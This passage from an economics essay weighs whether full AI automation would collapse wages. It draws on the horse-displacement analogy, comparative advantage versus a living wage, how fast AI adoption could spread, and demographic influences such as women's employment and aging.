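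This result relies on competition between companies, output doubling when all inputs double, and a constant interest rate. Caselli and Manning could not see why new technology would raise interest rates for long, but in the full-automation simulations it does. By Korinek and Suh's equations, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 percent a year to 40 percent and stays there, while wages end about 64 percent below their starting level. Normally each additional machine is worth less because there are only so many people to work with it, but a machine that can do everything needs no people. Caselli and Manning also accept that their comparison may not apply if robots become identical to people, since the supply of labor would then have no natural limit. They expect that case to end in total abundance, with wages and prices both at zero, but they do not model how an economy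 would get there.

Falling wages can also reduce later growth. In a model by Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, more productive robots can lower competing workers' wages so much that, after a generation, total output falls and all later generations are worse off. This is most likely when people care little about the future and when robot-made products are close substitutes for human-made ones.

None of these models predicts that everyone would be poor. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy grows by 18 percent a year after wages collapse, and the typical household's income grows too because it owns a share of the machines. Actual households own very unequal shares. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or public ownership of computing power. The past offers little guidance on either policy, because most people have always received most of their income from work.

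### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines made unnecessary. Clark writes that about a million horses worked in Britain in the early nineteenth century and that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By then, railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove machinery, but horses still plowed fields, pulled wagons short distances and worked in mines. The internal combustion engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses.

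In 1901, someone reasoning from history could have concluded that machines would not displace horses, since more horses were working than ever after a century of new machines. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the usual reassurance, that people spend their savings from cheaper goods on things that create new work, would also have applied to horses. Nothing in that reasoning requires the new work to go to people.

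Clark gave two reasons why people fared better. They can identify and handle objects, which is why people still stocked shelves and cleaned hotel rooms, and they understand other people's moods and thoughts, which helps them sell. Both are claims about what machines could not do, or could not do cheaply, in 2006. Clark warned that nothing in the record ensures that growth will keep benefiting workers as much.

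Albrecht argues that the comparison with horses still assumes too much about AI. For AI to replace people as completely as machines replaced horses, no dollar that anyone spends could reach a human worker at any point, including the people who design, ship, sell and maintain the product. Whenever AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over, and some of it will probably go to restaurants, care or live performances. American consumers spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where a larger share goes to workers. Albrecht cites research that attributes more than 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. He also cites experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had.

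Albrecht then considers an extreme case. If AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and workers receive 30 percent of the spending on the rest, their share of income is 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent. He presents this as a minimum, but other assumptions could make it lower. Workers now receive about 53 percent of the income of American businesses outside farming, so output per worker would have to grow almost twelvefold to keep their average pay from falling. That would take about a century at 2.5 percent growth a year, or 15 years at 18 percent.

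The economist Philip Trammell doubts that people will keep spending so much on human work. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as companies introduced more drinks. AI could similarly reduce the share of spending that goes to human services by inventing many new products. Albrecht replies that this would have to happen in every kind of human service at once. That is a good argument against wages of zero, but a weaker one against low wages, which would require only that too many people compete to provide the remaining services. Past spending also shifted to services that machines could not yet perform, so it does not show what people will choose when machines can perform them as well.

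### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Another argument for optimism relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could write 5 reports, but the person could write only half a report. Both sides can gain if the person cooks and the machine's owner pays her in reports. If reports sell for $1 each, a machine hour is worth $100, a meal costs $5 and she earns $10 an hour.

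If companies then build enough machines to bring the cost of a machine hour down to $1, reports cost 1 cent, meals cost 5 cents and she earns 10 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking and can still find work, and an hour's pay still buys 2 meals or 10 reports. But her room still costs $20 a day, because data centers need the same land and electricity. An eight-hour day used to bring in $80 and now brings in 80 cents, so she can't pay the rent despite her comparative advantage.

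Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed. He makes the same point about people. Economists have shown that a wage exists at which everyone can work, provided that people can replace machines easily enough, but this does not guarantee that the wage will be high.

Defenders can reply that AI would make living cheaper as well as lowering pay. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* takes the comparison with horses seriously, but its author acknowledged in a discussion that AGI might reduce costs more broadly than tractors did, which weakens the comparison. In the example above, the outcome depends on rent. If AI also made land and energy cheap, by building upward or generating far more electricity, 80 cents a day might be enough. The historical record offers little evidence about this, because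 wages have never had to fall that far.

### How quickly machines replaced people

Even if full automation would cut wages, it might come slowly enough for people to adjust. The Economist argues that new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It cites a 2012 paper by the economist Robert Gordon, who found that income per person in the world's leading economy has not grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. Countries that grew faster were copying technology from richer ones. The magazine reasons that if the leading economy changes slowly, it also destroys jobs slowly. Farming's share of English employment has fallen since the sixteenth century without a sudden collapse, and American farm employment took generations to fall after the invention of the tractor.

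Gordon's figure describes the past and is not a law of economics. Clark estimates that before 1800 technology typically advanced by well under 0.1 percent a year and that income per person had no upward trend. Someone who had applied the same reasoning in 1700 would have set the ceiling far too low. Still, Clark thinks the break was gradual and could reasonably be dated to 1600, 1800 or 1860, so on his account even the Industrial Revolution was not a sudden jump.

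Machines could also replace people quickly while growth stays under Gordon's ceiling. Suppose AI takes over 10 percent of all tasks in three years and does them at 70 percent of the old cost. Output rises by a factor of about 1.43^0.10, or by 3.6 percent, which adds only 1.2 percentage points a year to growth. But if the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to 50 percent, the wage formula gives a fall in pay of about 14 percent.

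The countries that grew faster by copying technology are evidence that economies can change quickly when the technology already exists. In the leading economy, the pace of invention seems to have limited growth, and AI might speed up invention. In Korinek and Suh's model, automating enough research makes growth accelerate without limit. Restrepo finds that growth speeds up but does not accelerate without limit, because it still depends on how quickly computing power expands.

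The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Only 24 percent of American businesses used AI in October, and productivity growth is normal by historical standards, which suggests slow change. Albrecht cites experiments in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40 percent and helped programmers finish a task 56 percent faster, but he notes that a hospital cannot reorganize its legal responsibilities as quickly as a company can release a chatbot. Steam power also spread slowly, because factories had to buy engines and rebuild around them.

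However, the share of businesses using AI had been 17 percent only eleven months earlier. If it kept rising at that pace, half of businesses would use AI by early 2030, whereas the tractor took decades to transform farming. The shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations grew from 15 to 19 percent in about a year, though AI may not have caused all of it. Companies can also deliver AI over the internet to computers their customers already own. According to Korinek and Suh, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months over the decade before 2024, while the performance of the best chips doubled about every two years. At those rates, training computing power would grow 256-fold in four years, and chip performance would grow fourfold.

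Some forecasts go well beyond Gordon's ceiling. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the American economy is 32 percent larger by 2030. Even if that means 32 percent larger than in 2026, growth would average about 7 percent a year, almost three times the historical maximum. Anthropic develops AI, so it has an interest in how important people think AI is. In each of its scenarios, workers move from cognitive occupations to others, and wages in cognitive occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI.

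The Economist reports that almost all of the losses of routine American jobs came during recessions, when companies had to reorganize to survive. If AI follows that pattern, its effect on employment could stay small for several years and then grow sharply within a few months. Retirement could not absorb such a sudden change, since only about 2.5 percent of workers retire in a typical year.

### Past influences that cannot repeat

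The employment record also reflects changes that are now largely complete, most clearly women's entry into paid work. Between 1950 and 2023, it added about 20 percentage points to the combined employment rate of prime-age American men and women. Closing the remaining 11-point gap between men's and women's employment rates would add only about 5.5 points.

Without another rise in women's employment as large as the last one, a fall in men's employment would show up much sooner in the combined employment rate for men and women. AI could therefore look more harmful than earlier machines even if its effect were the same. The effect on workers is less clear. Fewer newcomers would compete with them for jobs, which would support wages, but families would also add less new demand for the child care, cleaning and prepared food they once provided themselves.

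Population growth is also slowing, so the number of jobs could stop growing even if AI did no harm. People who cite job growth as evidence that automation is harmless would then have to conclude, just as wrongly, that AI was harmful.

Slower growth in the workforce makes workers scarcer, but it also means fewer new customers. Aging makes labor scarcer relative to demand, because retired people buy care, meals and transport without supplying labor. But aging would not protect wages for long if AI could do nearly everything. In Korinek and Suh's model with ten machines per worker, labor stops being scarce when machines can do 90.9 percent of tasks. With the same number of machines and a workforce a tenth smaller, the threshold would be 91.7 percent.
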